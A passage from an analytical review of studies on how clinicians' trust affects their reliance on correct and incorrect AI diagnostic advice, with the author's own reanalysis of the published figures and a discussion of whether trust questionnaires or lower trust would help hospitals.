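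She nevertheless concluded that her results did not support the trade-off, because the effect of confidence was not significant in this analysis and trust and confidence did not interact. But the trade-off doesn't require an interaction. If reliance depends on trust minus confidence, the effect of each is the same whatever the level of the other, which is roughly what she found. With 26 people divided into four groups, the test was too weak to show whether the trade-off exists.

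In the other study that asked about trust beforehand, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 GPs judged ten skin lesions, first alone and then with advice from a fictitious AI. The AI was wrong about two lesions, and the share of correct diagnoses on those fell from 46% to 22%, so the GPs must have given up at least half of their correct diagnoses (own arithmetic).

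Micocci and colleagues classed only five of the GPs (10%) as resilient to the wrong diagnoses. These five were more likely to use a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, and were somewhat more confident in dermatology. The researchers report only "moderate tendencies" for characteristics such as age, sex and initial trust. With so few resilient GPs, each of whom had seen only two wrong diagnoses, the study could easily have missed an effect of trust.

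### Trusting dermatologists followed more advice of both kinds

A much larger study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), separates how trust affects clinicians' responses to good advice from how it affects their responses to bad advice. In the study, 223 dermatologists each rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong about five of the 24 lesions.

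The advice had little influence. When dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected the error in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the correct diagnosis in 82 of 569 cases (14%). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, although always following the AI would have given 79%.

After the task, the dermatologists filled in questionnaires. Five items were about their trust in the AI they had just used, and six were about their general tendency to trust technology, with statements such as "Technology is reliable". The table shows the published coefficients converted into percentage points.

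| | Own errors corrected after right advice | Correct diagnoses kept after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system, per point on a 5-point scale | +5 | −7 |
| Propensity to trust technology, per point, acting through trust | +2.5 | −3 |
| Experience, per ten years, acting through trust | −1 | +1 |

Dermatologists who trusted the system more made better use of its correct advice but were also more easily misled by its wrong advice. The difference between 5 and 7 points is well within the margin of error (own arithmetic), so there is no sign that trust affected how well they told good advice from bad. Opposing effects like these could explain why trust had no significant effect on overall accuracy in the 2026 wound-care analysis.

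Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying difficult thinking did not predict reliance. Dermatologists who were more confident in their first answer followed the AI less, but confidence did not change the link between trust and reliance. Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how close the first rating was to either end of the scale. A rating near either end has to move further before the diagnosis changes, so dermatologists rated as confident would keep their diagnosis more often even if they gave the AI as much weight as the others did.

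Trust had a smaller effect than Küper and colleagues suggest. They report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in how often dermatologists corrected their errors and 21% in how often they kept correct diagnoses, but the published F statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures match the correlations, so the paper seems to have reported R as R², as the wound-care study did.

The timing problem also remains, because participants rated their trust after the task. The "acting through trust" figures assume that trust leads to reliance, but experienced dermatologists may have followed the AI less for other reasons and then reported less trust in it.

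Küper and colleagues suggest that overall reliance was low because the dermatologists were experts, averaging 15 years in the field, and because medical decisions carry high stakes. Members of the public followed the AI more in an earlier study with a similar design, in which they classified paintings by period. The dermatologists also saw only the AI's rating, without an explanation that might have persuaded them.

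The rating scale probably also kept the numbers low. On average, the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. Someone who started at 70 and saw a rating of 20 would typically have moved to 65, which still counts as malignant. We also can't safely conclude from the 14% and the 10% that wrong advice was more persuasive than right advice, because ratings from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist could therefore lose a correct diagnosis just by becoming unsure, while one who had rated a benign lesion as malignant, or the reverse, had to cross the whole middle range to correct the mistake.

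### Less trust in wrong advice, but frequent acceptance

Goddard thought it might have been better to ask about trust after each piece of advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that did this with 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after rating it.

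The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and did not accept 112 of the 680 right ones (16%), including 26 for which they ran out of time. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rating was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for comparable right ones. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily lead people to reject it.

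That gap between trust and behaviour may be smaller than it looks. The published model implies an average trust rating of about 3.9 for wrong recommendations and 4.7 for right ones (own arithmetic). The average for wrong recommendations is close to the middle of the scale, as we would expect if participants trusted and accepted about half of them and distrusted and rejected the rest. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants accepted the particular recommendations they trusted. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because participants rated their trust just after making their decision, and one of the three trust questions asked how likely they were to act on the advice.

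The 50% is a false agreement rate, and without participants' unaided answers, we can't tell how many of these errors the AI caused. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make these diagnoses alone, so they might have misjudged many of the cases anyway. The advice was also unusually bad, with more than half of it wrong.

The more participants in the pilot had said at the start that they would like to use AI in their practice, the higher they rated their trust in its recommendations, by 0.39 points for each point on a five-point scale. Initial trust in AI had no clear effect once the analysis took this wish into account. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that wanting to use AI and trusting it may be different things, which is another reason to be careful about treating perceived benefit as trust. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, and the size of this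 gap did not clearly depend on how much they wanted to use AI. The study doesn't report whether the keener participants accepted more wrong recommendations.

The ratings also changed quickly with experience. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 for the fourth recommendation, which was right, to 3.6 for the fifth, the first wrong one. If opinions can shift that much from one case to the next, a rating given at the end of a task probably depends a good deal on how the task went.

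### What a hospital could do with a trust questionnaire

These results give little reason to think that a questionnaire could identify the clinicians most at risk. Among the dermatologists, trust correlated at about −0.21 with keeping correct diagnoses. If a hospital picked the more trusting half of a group like this, about 57% of them would be in the half who were easier to mislead, compared with 50% if it picked at random (own arithmetic, assuming smoothly distributed scores). The real link may be somewhat stronger, because wrong advice contradicted fewer than three correct diagnoses per dermatologist, which makes each person's result unreliable. But the dermatologists gave these ratings after the task. To screen staff before introducing a system, a hospital would need ratings that predict behaviour in advance, and neither study of GPs found a clear link of that kind.

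Making everyone less trusting would have a drawback too, as the dermatologists' results show. If trust causes reliance and everyone's trust fell by one point, the dermatologists would keep about 40 more of the 569 correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted, but they would correct about 69 fewer of their 1,384 errors. The net benefit of the advice would fall by half, from 57 decisions to about 28 (own arithmetic).

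Whether less trust helps depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose that clinicians making a yes-or-no diagnosis switch to the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements whether it is right or wrong. Then:

accuracy with AI = unaided accuracy + share switched × (AI accuracy − unaided accuracy)

Switching less often therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is less accurate than the clinician. That was very probably the case in the wound-care experiment, where the AI was right half the time. But if clinicians were right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, switching in 30% of disagreements instead of 60% would halve the number of correct diagnoses they gave up, yet lower their accuracy from 86% to 83%.
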